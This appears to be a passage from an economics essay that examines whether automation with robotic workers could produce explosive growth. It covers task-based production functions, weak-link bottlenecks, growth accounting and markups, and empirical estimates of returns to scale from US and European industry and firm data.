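Y = [Φ^(1/σ)·K^ρ + (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

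K counts machines and robotic workers together, L counts people, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If machines can do 95% of tasks and σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.9025/K + 0.0025/L). The table shows an economy of 100 people that saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its machines to wear each year.

| Machines | Output | Annual growth of the machine stock |
|---|---|---|
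| 1,900 | 2,000 | 16% |
| 3,800 | 3,810 | 15% |
| 19,000 | 13,793 | 9.5% |
| 123,900 | 30,975 | 0% |

Returns to scale are constant throughout. Doubling the inputs in the top row, to 3,800 machines and 200 people, would exactly double output to 4,000. But the number of people stays at 100, so growth fades and then stops. Even with unlimited machines, output could not pass 40,000. If machines could also do the last 5% of tasks, output would be K + L, and growth would settle at 15% a year.

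The ceiling drops from 40,000 to about 7,200 if σ is 0.3, and disappears if σ is 1 or more. The human tasks play the same role here as scarce land does in the case for decreasing returns.

### Essential tasks that are hard to improve

Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may be limited less by what an economy does well than by what is essential and yet hard to improve. They connect this to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency for spending to shift towards work whose productivity grows slowly. In the example, people earn 5% of income when there are 1,900 machines and 77% when growth stops. Aghion and colleagues do not treat the limit as permanent, since growth in their model can still explode if machines take over all of production and research.

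Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links and gives radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists today, and they are paid more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since AI could do all of their tasks.

The income that computers earn is better evidence than any one occupation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as its price fell. The falling share suggests an elasticity of substitution below 1, at least for the tasks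 that computers have done so far.

### How far slow human improvement has limited growth

Jones and Tonetti also try to measure the effect of weak links on past growth. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and machines take over a task once they cost less. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, in line with a review of many studies of capital and labour.

No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines took them over. For American private business as a whole, the automated share of tasks rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

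The rest follows from growth figures for 1950 to 2023. Labour's productivity, adjusted for its share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Automation raises this figure by concentrating people on fewer tasks, which in the model adds 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points a year. By this calculation, none of the growth came from people getting better at a given task. Yet total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined inputs, grew by 1.2% a year. Machines earned about 35% of income, so to account for that growth they must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

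Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but people had automated no new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would not have occurred. By this estimate, better machines raised output mainly because people kept automating more tasks.

These numbers are fragile. If tasks were automated at half the rate given by ChatGPT, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The gap could still be large, but the method could no longer show it. The calculation also assumes that the next tasks to be automated use at least as much labour as the average remaining one. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more across sectors, and in their March draft they lowered that minimum to 3.

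### What the estimates imply for future growth

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate the future, adding research that improves both machines and people. If machines improve as they have across private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. If every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May 2026 give an income gain of 15% in the first case and growth of 13% in the second.

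If machines never take over 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. They chose that rate by introspection. But if machines improve at the historical pace, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether the last tasks are ever automated.

Growth could be slow in these decades and still become fast later. Suppose the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and the population grows by 1% a year. The parameters then imply long-run growth of 19% a year, even if machines improve only at the historical pace, though the economy would take a very long time to reach that rate.

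Jones and Tonetti's production function has constant returns to capital and labour when technology is fixed, as the compounding argument requires. If machines take over every task, output becomes proportional to capital and growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti therefore differ from those who expect rapid compounding over how long people remain essential. In the abstract of his paper, Jones writes that faster growth requires machines to take over "the vast majority of the weak links".

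Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, locates the disagreement in the same place. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. He argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. That is right within the model, because investment could then expand all tasks at the same rate. His date for capable robots is much less well supported. It relies partly on measurements by METR, a research organisation, of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and he simply asserts that the trend will carry over to physical work.

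### Growth tied to computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes constant returns in all work and supposes that AI can eventually do every task, given enough computing power. He still gets no explosion. Once machines do all the essential work, output becomes:

Y = A·(Q + H)

Q is the economy's total computing resources. For physical work, Restrepo lets Q include energy and machinery control. H is what people contribute, measured by the computing it would take to replace them. As Q grows, H becomes negligible relative to Q, and output grows at the same rate as Q.

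That result depends on taking the growth of Q as given, which Restrepo bases on trends such as Moore's Law. He does not model how much output people spend on chips and power. Suppose they spend a fraction s of output, each unit spent buys b units of computing, and a fraction δ of computing wears out each year. Once H is negligible, computing grows at the rate s·A·b − δ, which is the same compounding formula. Restrepo's model is therefore compatible with the robotic-worker argument, but it leaves out the investment that drives growth in that argument.

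The same assumption rules out acceleration when AI does research. If doubling research makes technology 25% more advanced, as in the estimate for the American economy, and computing grows 30% a year, output grows about 40% a year. Better technology cannot make computing grow faster, so output growth stays at about 40%.

Restrepo also allows some work to remain human without limiting growth. He calls work a bottleneck if output can keep growing only if that work expands without limit or becomes infinitely valuable. Energy production and logistics are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. In Jones and Tonetti's model every task is a bottleneck, so a theatre that uses only human actors holds back output in the same way as a steelworks that cannot find electricians. Restrepo's distinction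 seems more realistic, though nobody has measured how much of today's work is of each kind.

### When partial automation is enough

Korinek and Suh find that output can be linear in capital even before machines can do everything. This happens as long as the number of machines per person is no more than:

Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

If machines can do 95% of tasks, the limit is 19 machines per person. Below that limit, people do all the tasks machines can't do and have time left for some of the automated ones. Each new machine lets someone move from an automated task to a human one, so all tasks expand together. Output is K + L, so an extra machine adds as much as an extra person. Above the limit, everyone is already doing human tasks, and further machines bring diminishing returns.

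The top row of the table is exactly at this limit. Below it, the elasticity of substitution has no effect, so growth does not slow even when tasks are almost useless without each other. The limit is only 4 machines per person at 80% automation, and it rises to 99 at 99% automation.

Workers do badly in the linear region because their pay falls to what a machine earns. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a burst of automation pushes the economy into this region, and wages collapse and recover only after enough machines have accumulated to make people scarce again. Today's economy has not reached this region, since people still earn more than the machines that could replace them in some tasks.

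Compounding can therefore begin while people still do some of the tasks, but it lasts only as long as automation keeps ahead of investment. If Φ stops at 95%, the linear stretch ends at 19 machines per person. If Φ reaches 100%, the linear stretch continues indefinitely unless something else, such as land, runs short.

### One task in 20

Binder uses the same logic to answer the weak-link objection. He argues that if people must still do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 can help with that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects that AI would probably have learned to do the remaining tasks by then.

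The reply is strong if workers can move between tasks. Suppose people start evenly spread over all tasks, and machines then do 95% of the tasks in unlimited quantities. The next table shows how many times output could multiply.

| Elasticity between tasks | If freed workers do nothing | If they all move to the human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
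| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Binder's 20-fold figure is the lowest in the right-hand column, so it is cautious under full mobility. The middle column holds the output of every other task fixed, so freed workers contribute nothing. Some of the smallest gains in this debate rest on the same assumption, including Jones and Tonetti's calculation that unlimited productivity in cognitive work earning a third of GDP would raise output by only about 19% (they give 18%). A similar calculation by Jones gives 19% for half of all inputs. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's calculation, describes it as purely illustrative. Jones and Tonetti's long-run simulations do let workers move, and growth there is slow because automation spreads slowly.

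Binder's figure also depends on "one task in 20" meaning a twentieth of the work that people do now. In Jones and Tonetti's count, people now do only 19% of all tasks, because machines took over the rest long ago. If people keep 5% of all tasks, they keep about a quarter of their present work, and moving everyone into it allows an expansion of less than fourfold.

Moving workers to the remaining tasks is harder than the arithmetic implies. In Restrepo's terms, Binder assumes a universal skill that fits any task, whereas at the other extreme each person's skill fits only one. The 20-fold expansion would shrink to about 10-fold if only half of the freed workers could learn the remaining jobs, and to about threefold if only a tenth could. This would matter a great deal if the last human tasks were surgery or the repair of complex equipment, but little if they were simple. Binder replies that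 care work and many professional services do not limit an industrial economy, which mostly needs construction, machining and assembly. That narrows the problem to human tasks within those industries.

The time needed for retraining is another obstacle, and Binder doesn't estimate how long it would take or what it would cost. Suppose a twentieth of America's 165 million workers, about 8 million people, do the human tasks at first. If output doubles every year and needs those tasks in fixed proportion, the number of people doing them must double every year too. In the fourth year, 66 million people would have to start new jobs. If training took two years, three people would need to be in training for every one at work. If it took four years, the ratio would be 15 to one, so about 124 million people would have to begin training at once.

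Workers would have some time to prepare during the early build-out, since Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years. AI tutors might also shorten the training. But if retraining takes longer than building the machines, output could stall well short of a 20-fold expansion, even with enough people available to do the work.

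## What growth accounting assumes and what it can test

Economists use statistics on output, working hours and capital, which go back many decades, to split output growth into the part that extra inputs explain and the part they don't. The standard version of this method, called growth accounting, can't measure γ because it assumes that γ is 1, and nothing in its results would show if that were wrong.

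### Solow's method

Almost all later growth accounting builds on a 1957 paper by Robert Solow. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* (Hall, 1989) sets out the reasoning in three steps. As an example, an economy's output might grow by 3% a year, hours worked by 1% and capital by 4%, with workers receiving two-thirds of all income.

The first step in growth accounting is to estimate how much growth came from extra labour. This requires the elasticity of output with respect to labour (labour's exponent in a Cobb-Douglas function), which no statistical office records. Solow assumed competitive markets, in which this elasticity equals labour's share of income. If that share is 0.67, 1% more labour adds 0.67 percentage points to growth.

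The second step does the same for capital. Under constant returns, the two elasticities add up to 1, so capital's must be one-third, and 4% more capital adds 1.33 points. The last step subtracts both contributions, which total 2 points, from output growth. The remaining 1 point is growth in total factor productivity, also known as the Solow residual.

Growth accounting became standard because it works for almost any production function and needs no statistical estimation. But it assumes both competition and constant returns to scale without testing them.

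### Why the shares add up to one

In published accounts the shares of labour and capital nearly always add up to one. This usually follows from how statisticians calculate capital income, so it is not evidence that the elasticities also add up to one. Wage payments leave a record, but firms own most of their capital and pay no rent for it. Statisticians therefore usually treat all income that doesn't go to workers as capital income. Basu (2019), in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?*, notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes total cost equals total revenue when it calculates industry shares.

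If γ were 1.1, paying every input the value of what its last unit adds would cost 110% of output, so firms would have to pay less and charge a markup. If γ were 0.9, the same rule would leave 10% of output as profit or as income for an unlisted input. The published shares could be two-thirds and one-third in both cases, because capital is assigned whatever is left after labor is paid.

Growth accounting can miss land in the same way. If the capital stock leaves out land but capital income includes land rent, the shares still add up to one. If land earns 5% of income in the example, the calculation gives capital's 4% growth too much weight and overstates its contribution to output growth by 0.2 percentage points.

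One can estimate capital's cost independently by multiplying the value of the capital stock by the sum of the return that investors require and the rate of depreciation. If output is 100, wages are 60 and the capital stock is worth 300, a required return of 5% and depreciation of 5% put capital's cost at 30. That leaves a pure profit of 10, and the shares of labour and capital add up to only 0.9. We still can't infer γ from this, since a markup could produce the same profit under constant returns. The estimate is also sensitive to the required return, and raising it by one percentage point would cut the profit from 10 to 7.

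### Where the error goes

If the true γ isn't 1, the mistake ends up in total factor productivity. With cost shares as weights, Hall shows that:

measured productivity growth = true technology growth + (γ − 1) × growth of combined inputs

In the example, combined inputs grow by 2% a year and measured productivity grows by 1%. That result is consistent with all three economies in this table.

| True scale elasticity | Growth that inputs really explain | True technology growth | Measured productivity growth |
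|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1% |

If γ is 1.1, growth accounting attributes to technology some growth that came from increased scale. If γ is 0.9, it understates technological improvement, because output rises less than proportionally as inputs grow. Decades of such data would not separate the effects of scale and technology if inputs and technology both grew steadily, because the two effects would rise together every year.

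The error is small here only because inputs grow slowly. If robotic workers made combined inputs grow by 30% a year while technology improved by 1%, measured productivity growth would be about 4% with a γ of 1.1 and about −2% with a γ of 0.9. An automated economy would provide much better evidence about γ than today's economy does, but too late to help forecast the automated economy itself.

### Hall's attempt to test the assumptions

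Robert Hall, an economist at Stanford, saw a way to test Solow's assumptions using ordinary year-to-year fluctuations in the economy. If the residual measures technology, it should not respond to events unrelated to technology. When a government orders more tanks, for example, tank factories hire more people and make more tanks, but their methods don't change. If combined inputs rise by 5% and output also rises by 5%, returns to scale are constant. If output rises by 5.5%, returns to scale (γ) are 1.1, provided the statistics count every input.

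The test needs such outside events because firms also expand when technology improves. If a better process raises productivity by 2% and firms respond by using 4% more inputs, output rises by about 6% under constant returns. Dividing output growth by input growth would then give a γ of about 1.5 instead of 1.

Hall used three sources of change that he considered unrelated to technology: American military spending, the world oil price and the party of the president. He included the last because output of services, durable goods and regulated industries had grown faster under Democrats. In annual data from 1953 to 1984, measured productivity tended to rise when these factors raised output, which it should not have done. The oil price gave the strongest evidence, but it is also the most disputable source, since a jump in energy costs might force firms to produce differently. Military spending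 is a more convincing choice, but its results were rarely significant.

Hall then compared two versions of the residual. One weights inputs by their share of revenue, as Solow did, and goes wrong if firms have market power or if γ isn't 1. The other weights them by their share of cost, and should go wrong only if γ isn't 1. Both failed about equally, because cost and revenue were nearly the same in most industries, where Hall found little pure profit. He concluded that increasing returns were the main cause of the failures.

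The estimates are hard to believe. They put γ above 1.5 in six of seven broad sectors and above 3 in three of them. The estimate for chemicals is 139, and the one for petroleum and coal is below zero. Such numbers appear when recorded inputs barely respond to an event, because Hall is then dividing by a number close to zero.

A likely reason is that firms meet a rush of orders partly in ways that don't show up in official data, such as running machines for an extra shift or having people work harder. If output and true inputs both rise by 6% but the statistics record only a 4% rise in inputs, constant returns look like a γ of 1.5. Hall replied that this explanation would require effort to have been more than 10% above normal for three years running in the mid-1960s. He also cited a survey of almost 200 factory managers, in which slightly more said that effort rose in a slump than said it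 fell. These are fair points against effort as the whole explanation, but Basu notes that estimated markups and returns to scale fall sharply once researchers control for how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

Hall also used value added, which leaves out materials. Basu and Fernald (1993) show in *Constant Returns and Small Markups in U.S. Manufacturing* that when firms charge markups, this omission can make returns to scale look increasing, because some of what materials contribute is attributed to labour and capital. When they added materials to Hall's data, the increasing returns disappeared.

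Another explanation would support the expectation of rapid compounding. Each firm might have constant returns but become more productive when its suppliers and customers are busy too, so that γ is above 1 only for the economy as a whole. Hall cites work by Ricardo Caballero and Richard Lyons that favours this explanation, but Basu and Fernald argue that that work has the same problem with value added.

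The robotic-worker argument depends on what happens when an economy builds a second set of factories, but even with perfect data, the test would measure only what happens when existing factories get busier for a year or two.

### How scale, markups and profits fit together

Measuring profits gives another check on γ. A firm has total cost C, including a normal return on its capital, and makes Y units. If it adds 1% to every input, it spends C/100 more and makes γ·Y/100 more units. The cost of one more unit is therefore:

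marginal cost = C ÷ (γ·Y)

The markup is the price P divided by this marginal cost, or γ·P·Y/C. Since P·Y is revenue and C/(P·Y) is 1 minus the profit share of revenue, it follows that:

γ = markup × (1 − profit share of revenue)

For example, a firm with a γ of 1.05 sells 100 units at $1 each, and its costs are $95. An extra 1% of inputs costs 95 cents and yields 1.05 units, so marginal cost is about 90.5 cents and the markup is 1.105. Multiplying the markup by the ratio of costs to revenue, 0.95, gives the firm's γ of 1.05.

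Markups alone therefore can't be used to determine returns to scale, because they can reflect profit, increasing returns or both. Hall (2018), in *New Evidence on the Markup of Prices over Marginal Costs*, points out that free entry drives profit to zero, but price still exceeds marginal cost wherever firms have fixed costs to cover.

Anyone who knows two of the three numbers can calculate the third. Ahmad, Fernald and Khan (2019), in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production, Redux*, estimate constant or slightly decreasing returns in American industries over about 30 years. They combine this with their estimate of profits to get a markup of about 12%. If γ is exactly 1, a 12% markup means that profits are about 11% of revenue. The next table shows what other markups would imply.

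| Markup | γ if profits are 5% of revenue | γ if profits are 10% of revenue | Profit share needed for a γ of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 11% |
| 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 20% |
| 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 29% |
| 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.45 | 38% |

A large markup implies either very large profits or strongly increasing returns. Ahmad and colleagues find no sign of such returns in the aggregate data, so they reject the 15–40% markups that other recent studies report. The dispute over markups is therefore also about whether constant returns fit the evidence.

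### The dispute over markups

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) makes the best-known case for large markups. It estimates that the average American markup rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61%. The median firm's markup did not change. The average rose because the highest markups rose sharply and because high-markup firms gained market share.

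Their method needs only one input that firms can adjust freely. The markup equals the elasticity of output with respect to that input, divided by the input's share of revenue. If 1% more of the input raises output by 0.8% and spending on the input is 64% of revenue, the markup is 0.8 ÷ 0.64, or 1.25. If the share later falls to 50% and the elasticity stays the same, the markup rises to 1.6. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require measuring profits or the cost of capital, since estimates of both are uncertain.

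Basu uses the identity to argue that the results can't be right. A 2018 draft by De Loecker and colleagues put average returns to scale at about 1.05. Combined with a markup of 1.61, that implies profits of about 35% of sales. Since total sales are about twice GDP, profits would be 70% of GDP. Workers receive nearly 60% of GDP, so profits and labor income would add up to more than GDP.

The calculation applies the average markup to every firm, though Basu accepts that it should be done firm by firm. Allowing for differences between firms lowers the implied profits. If half of all sales carry a markup of 1.1 and half carry 2.12, the average is still 1.61, but with a γ of 1.05 everywhere, profits fall from 35% to about 28% of sales, which is still far too high. Profits could be modest if the firms with high markups also had large fixed costs, as software companies do, but then their γ would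 be well above 1.05.

Such fixed costs give individual companies a high γ, but they may not do the same for an economy of robotic workers. A software company can double its sales without writing its program again, but an economy that doubles by adding more companies, each with its own program to write, pays the fixed costs again.

The estimated markup also depends heavily on the choice of input. De Loecker and colleagues use the "cost of goods sold", an accounting category that covers most materials and some labour but excludes administration and marketing. If firms have shifted spending from the cost of goods sold to administration and marketing, the input's share of revenue falls and the markup seems to rise. De Loecker and colleagues reply that markups still rise, from about 1 to 1.32, when they count the excluded expenses as a separate overhead input.

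*Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that change one choice at a time on the same data. The table gives US results from James Traina, from Lucia Foster and two co-authors, and from Mert Demirer.

| Data | Choice | Change in average markup |
|---|---|---|
| Listed firms, 1950–2016 | Cost of goods sold only | 1.19 to 1.45 |
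| Listed firms, 1950–2016 | Administration and marketing included | 1.15 to 1.17 |
| Factories, 1977–2012 | Same technology across broad industries | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Factories, 1977–2012 | Same technology only within narrow industries | 1.0 to 0.99 |
| Manufacturing, 1961–2018 | Technology improves all inputs equally | 1.30 to 1.50 |
| Manufacturing, 1961–2018 | Technology can favour labour | 1.25 to 1.30 |

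In theory, markups calculated from any freely adjustable input should be the same. But Devesh Raval found that in American manufacturing between 1970 and 2010, markups nearly doubled when he calculated them from labour and fell by half when he used materials. Fernald and colleagues explain that the markup in this method is a residual, like Solow's measure of productivity, so it includes every error in the data and the model.

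Studies that start from profits find a smaller rise in the markup. Basu describes a calculation by Simcha Barkai in which pure profit grew from 2.2% of American value added in 1984 to 15.7% in 2014. Under constant returns, this implies that the markup rose from 1.02 to 1.19. But Barkai assumes constant returns (γ = 1), so his result can't also be evidence for them. Some of the profit he measures may also come from an error in the cost of capital. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that the income left over after wages and estimated capital costs was also high in the 1960s, well before the supposed rise in market power.

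Basu concludes that markups have either stayed stable or risen modestly, which seems to me the best reading of the evidence. A rise in markups of about 7% would explain the whole genuine fall in labour's share of income since 1980, if labour's elasticity had not changed. Markups of that size are compatible with a γ near 1, but also with values some way above or below it, because nobody knows the profit share to within a few percentage points.

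### What the accounts can rule out

Growth accounting can still exclude extreme values of γ if we assume that technology doesn't get worse. Basu does this with Hall's later estimates for 60 American industries, which put the average markup at about 1.3. Because firms add their own markup to materials that already carry one, the markup on the economy's value added is about 1.9. If profit were zero, γ for labour and capital would also be about 1.9.

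In 2015, output in American private business outside farming grew by 3.5%, while combined labour and capital grew by 2.7%. If γ were 1.9, the growth in inputs alone would have raised output by 5.1%, so technology must have deteriorated by 1.6% that year. Basu considers that implausible for the whole American economy. Any γ above about 1.3 would imply some technological decline that year, though one year's figures are only a rough guide because firms also vary how hard they use their workers and machines.

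The same data can't distinguish between values of γ close to 1. Technology would have improved by 0.8% with constant returns, by 0.5% with a γ of 1.1 and by 1.1% with a γ of 0.9, and all three are ordinary rates of progress. The accounts are therefore consistent with constant returns but do not confirm them. They can't rule out an automated economy whose growth fades or one whose growth speeds up.

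## What estimates from industries and firms find

Growth accounting has to assume a value for γ, but regressions can estimate it. An economist fits a line through many observations of how fast an industry's or a firm's inputs and output grew, and the slope of the line is the estimate of γ. Most of these estimates lie between about 0.9 and 1.1. Whether that is close enough to 1 depends on how far one wants to extrapolate.

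### American industries from 1959 to 1989

The standard reference is Basu and Fernald (1997), *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production*. They divided the American private economy into 34 industries, 21 of them in manufacturing, and followed each from 1959 to 1989. For each industry they regressed growth in gross output on growth in capital, labour and materials, weighting each input by its share of cost. They concluded that a typical industry has approximately constant returns.

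The figures in the table come from their 1995 working paper. The top row averages the separate industry estimates. The bottom row treats each column as a single producer, uses value added, and corrects for shifts between industries.

| Estimate of γ | Private economy | All manufacturing | Durable goods | Non-durable goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross output, average of industries | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.77 |
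| Value added, whole sector, corrected | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.36 | 0.81 |

The standard errors in the top row are only 0.02 to 0.05, so chance can't explain the gap between durable goods (such as cars and machinery) and non-durable goods (such as food and clothing). The average of 0.83 is also well short of constant returns. It comes from the simplest version of the regression, which doesn't account for firms expanding when their technology improves and so should make returns look too high. But when Basu and Fernald allowed for this using the same variables as Hall (military spending, oil prices and the president's party), the industry estimates rose and became less precise.

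Three things about these results puzzled Basu and Fernald. Estimated returns to scale were higher for whole sectors than for the industries within them, many industries seemed to have decreasing returns but made little profit, and estimates based on value added differed from those based on gross output.

### Why whole sectors show higher returns than their industries

Shifts of resources between industries can look like increasing returns. Suppose two industries with constant returns each use $100 of inputs. One charges a markup and sells its output for $120, while the other sells its output for $100. In a boom, the high-markup industry uses 10% more inputs and the other uses 2% more. Total inputs rise by 6%, but total output rises from $220 to $234, or 6.4%. An economist who saw only the totals would estimate a γ of 1.06.

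American booms do look like this, because durable-goods industries fluctuate more than the rest of the economy. In *Aggregate Productivity and the Productivity of Aggregates* (Basu and Fernald, 1995), controlling for such shifts removes nearly all the evidence of increasing returns in the private economy. The shifts also undermine Hall's choice of outside events. A jump in the oil price changes which industries expand, and so changes total output for a reason unrelated to returns to scale. Basu and Fernald found that oil prices did predict the shifts, and concluded that they and many others had used events that are not valid for whole sectors.

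The extra output in the example is real, and *Why Is Productivity Procyclical?* (Basu and Fernald, 2000) argues against dismissing such gains as a statistical bias. But an economy gets these gains only while resources are moving between industries. If both industries in the example expanded by 6%, output would rise by exactly 6%. An economy of robotic workers might gain from such shifts during its early build-out, when machinery and metals have to grow fastest, but the gains would stop once all its industries grew at the same rate.

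### Low returns without high profits

A γ of 0.77 in non-durable manufacturing is hard to reconcile with how firms behave. The identity linking scale, markups and profits implies that firms pricing at marginal cost would keep 23% of their revenue as pure profit. If they made no profit, their prices would be 23% below marginal cost, and they could gain by producing less. American firms in this period did not make large profits and had no apparent reason to price below marginal cost. Owners could also avoid such low returns to scale by building a second plant like the first.

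Random errors in the data are one possible explanation. *Is Rising Returns to Scale a Figment of Poor Data?* uses firm-level data and finds the same pattern as Basu and Fernald, with decreasing returns for firms and higher estimates for larger groupings. It attributes both results to errors in measured inputs, and calculates that an error of 7.5–10% in hours worked would be enough to produce the pattern.

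The reason is that errors flatten the fitted line. Suppose a firm's true input growth typically varies by 15 percentage points from year to year, and errors add another 7.5 points of variation. The estimated γ is then the true value multiplied by:

15² ÷ (15² + 7.5²) = 0.8

A firm with constant returns appears to have a γ of 0.8. In the total for 100 such firms, independent errors mostly cancel, leaving error variation of about 0.75 points. If total inputs vary by 3 points, the estimated γ rises to 0.94, closer to the true value of 1, even though production has not changed.

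*Is Rising Returns to Scale a Figment of Poor Data?* also reports that shifts between producers, Basu and Fernald's explanation, do not drive the rise in its own data. The two explanations may each be right at a different level of aggregation. Random errors matter most for single firms, and much of their effect should already have disappeared in industry data, which is where Basu and Fernald start. Non-durable goods remain hard to explain either way. Altuğ and Filiztekin compared productivity measured from quantities with productivity measured from prices, which should agree. Allowing for capital that firms can't adjust quickly helped to reconcile the two measures in durable goods but not in non-durable goods.

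### From gross output to value added

Firms produce gross output, such as shoes or haircuts, while GDP is the sum of value added. For a whole economy, the relevant γ measures how final output responds to labour and capital, because the economy makes its own materials. A small departure from constant returns in gross output becomes a larger one in value added.

Suppose every industry has a γ of 1.05, and materials from other such industries make up half its costs. If labour and capital grow by 1%, output grows by more than 1%. So does the supply of materials, which raises output again. When everything has adjusted, the economy-wide scale elasticity is:

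γ for value added = γ × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − γ × m)

where m is the share of materials in costs. With m at 0.5, a γ of 1.05 becomes 1.11, and a γ of 0.95 becomes 0.90. Basu and Fernald made this conversion industry by industry. Their 1.07 for durable goods became 1.28, and their 0.77 for non-durable goods became 0.66.

When Basu and Fernald tried the simpler method of regressing value added directly on labour and capital, without the conversion, the estimates differed substantially from the converted ones and depended more on the details of the method. Part of the reason is the problem they had found in Hall's work, that markups cause statisticians to credit some of the contribution of materials to labour and capital. Shifts between industries account for much of the rest. With a correction for these shifts, the converted and direct estimates were 1.26 and 1.19 for manufacturing, 1.33 and 1.36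 for durable goods, and 0.87 and 0.81 for non-durable goods. The differences within these pairs are well within the margin of error.

The high estimate of returns to scale in durable goods could matter for robotic workers, because machinery rises from about 1% of output to 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. An economy that copied itself might therefore have higher returns to scale than today's average industry. But durable-goods makers leave the most capacity idle in recessions, which makes their returns look higher than they are.

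Ahmad and colleagues repeated the exercise for roughly the three decades before 2019, using two separate sets of industry data, and again found constant or slightly decreasing returns. Together with the earlier study, this covers about 60 years of American production, during which manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy and computers spread through most of it, so the result probably doesn't depend on one period. The two studies could still share biases, because they use similar methods and official industry data.

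### Firms in five European countries

Records of individual firms allow much finer comparisons. *Returns to Scale: New Evidence from Administrative Firm-Level Data* (McAdam, Meinen and colleagues, 2024), published by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, uses the accounts of about 400,000 firms a year in Belgium, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain between 2008 and 2018. It leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees and estimates γ separately for 373 narrow industries.

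The average estimate is 0.98, and individual industries range from 0.74 for a category of staffing services to 1.18 for office machinery rental. The next table shows how many industries in each sector differ from constant returns by more than chance would explain.

| Sector | Average γ | Decreasing | Constant | Increasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 1.00 | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| Construction | 0.97 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
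| Wholesale and retail | 0.98 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Transport and storage | 1.00 | 6% | 82% | 12% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 0.92 | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Information technology | 0.98 | 17% | 72% | 11% |
| Professional services | 0.94 | 58% | 32% | 11% |
| Administrative services | 0.91 | 68% | 29% | 4% |
| All industries | 0.98 | 32% | 58% | 10% |

The pattern is plausible, since event caterers and consultants tend to be small and local, as one would expect if growing made them less efficient. Returns to scale average 1.05 among manufacturers of computers and electronics. Large firms also seem to have higher returns to scale, because the overall average rises to 1.03 when firms are weighted by output.

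These figures are based on the assumption that firms have no power over their prices. When McAdam and colleagues drop that assumption, the average rises to 1.08 and the share of industries with constant returns rises to 82%, while 15% have increasing returns and 3% have decreasing returns. Much of the 82% probably reflects weaker data rather than stronger support for constant returns. The method produces usable results for only 219 industries, and the estimates are almost four times as spread out, from 0.46 to 1.92. When each estimate is that uncertain, few of them can be shown to differ from 1.

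### Firms in Britain and North America

Kariel and Savagar (2024), in *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity*, applied the same basic method to about 813,000 observations of British firms from 1997 to 2021. Their estimates of γ for 62 industries range from 0.91 to 1.99. Of these, 45 are between 0.90 and 1.10, but only 24 are between 0.95 and 1.05. The 17 outside the wider band are all above 1.10. The British estimates therefore lean towards increasing returns, whereas the main European estimates lean slightly towards decreasing returns.

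Prices offer a rough check on such estimates. If a firm's costs rise as it expands, it should charge more when its sales grow. *Rising Marginal Costs, Rising Prices?* (2025) estimates returns for 10 broad industries and finds this pattern where returns are decreasing, but almost no relationship between sales and prices where they are increasing. The estimates therefore reflect something about costs. However, prices can also rise with sales because existing factories are at capacity that year, and such a rise is little guide to the cost of building more factories.

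Chan, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable vs. Productive Technologies*, used administrative data on Canadian and American firms and let γ vary by firm. They found that larger firms have higher returns to scale than smaller ones, even within an industry. The whole difference comes from materials and other purchased inputs. Buying 1% more of these raises output more at large firms than at small ones. An economy as a whole has no outside supplier, so this advantage may not fully carry over to it.

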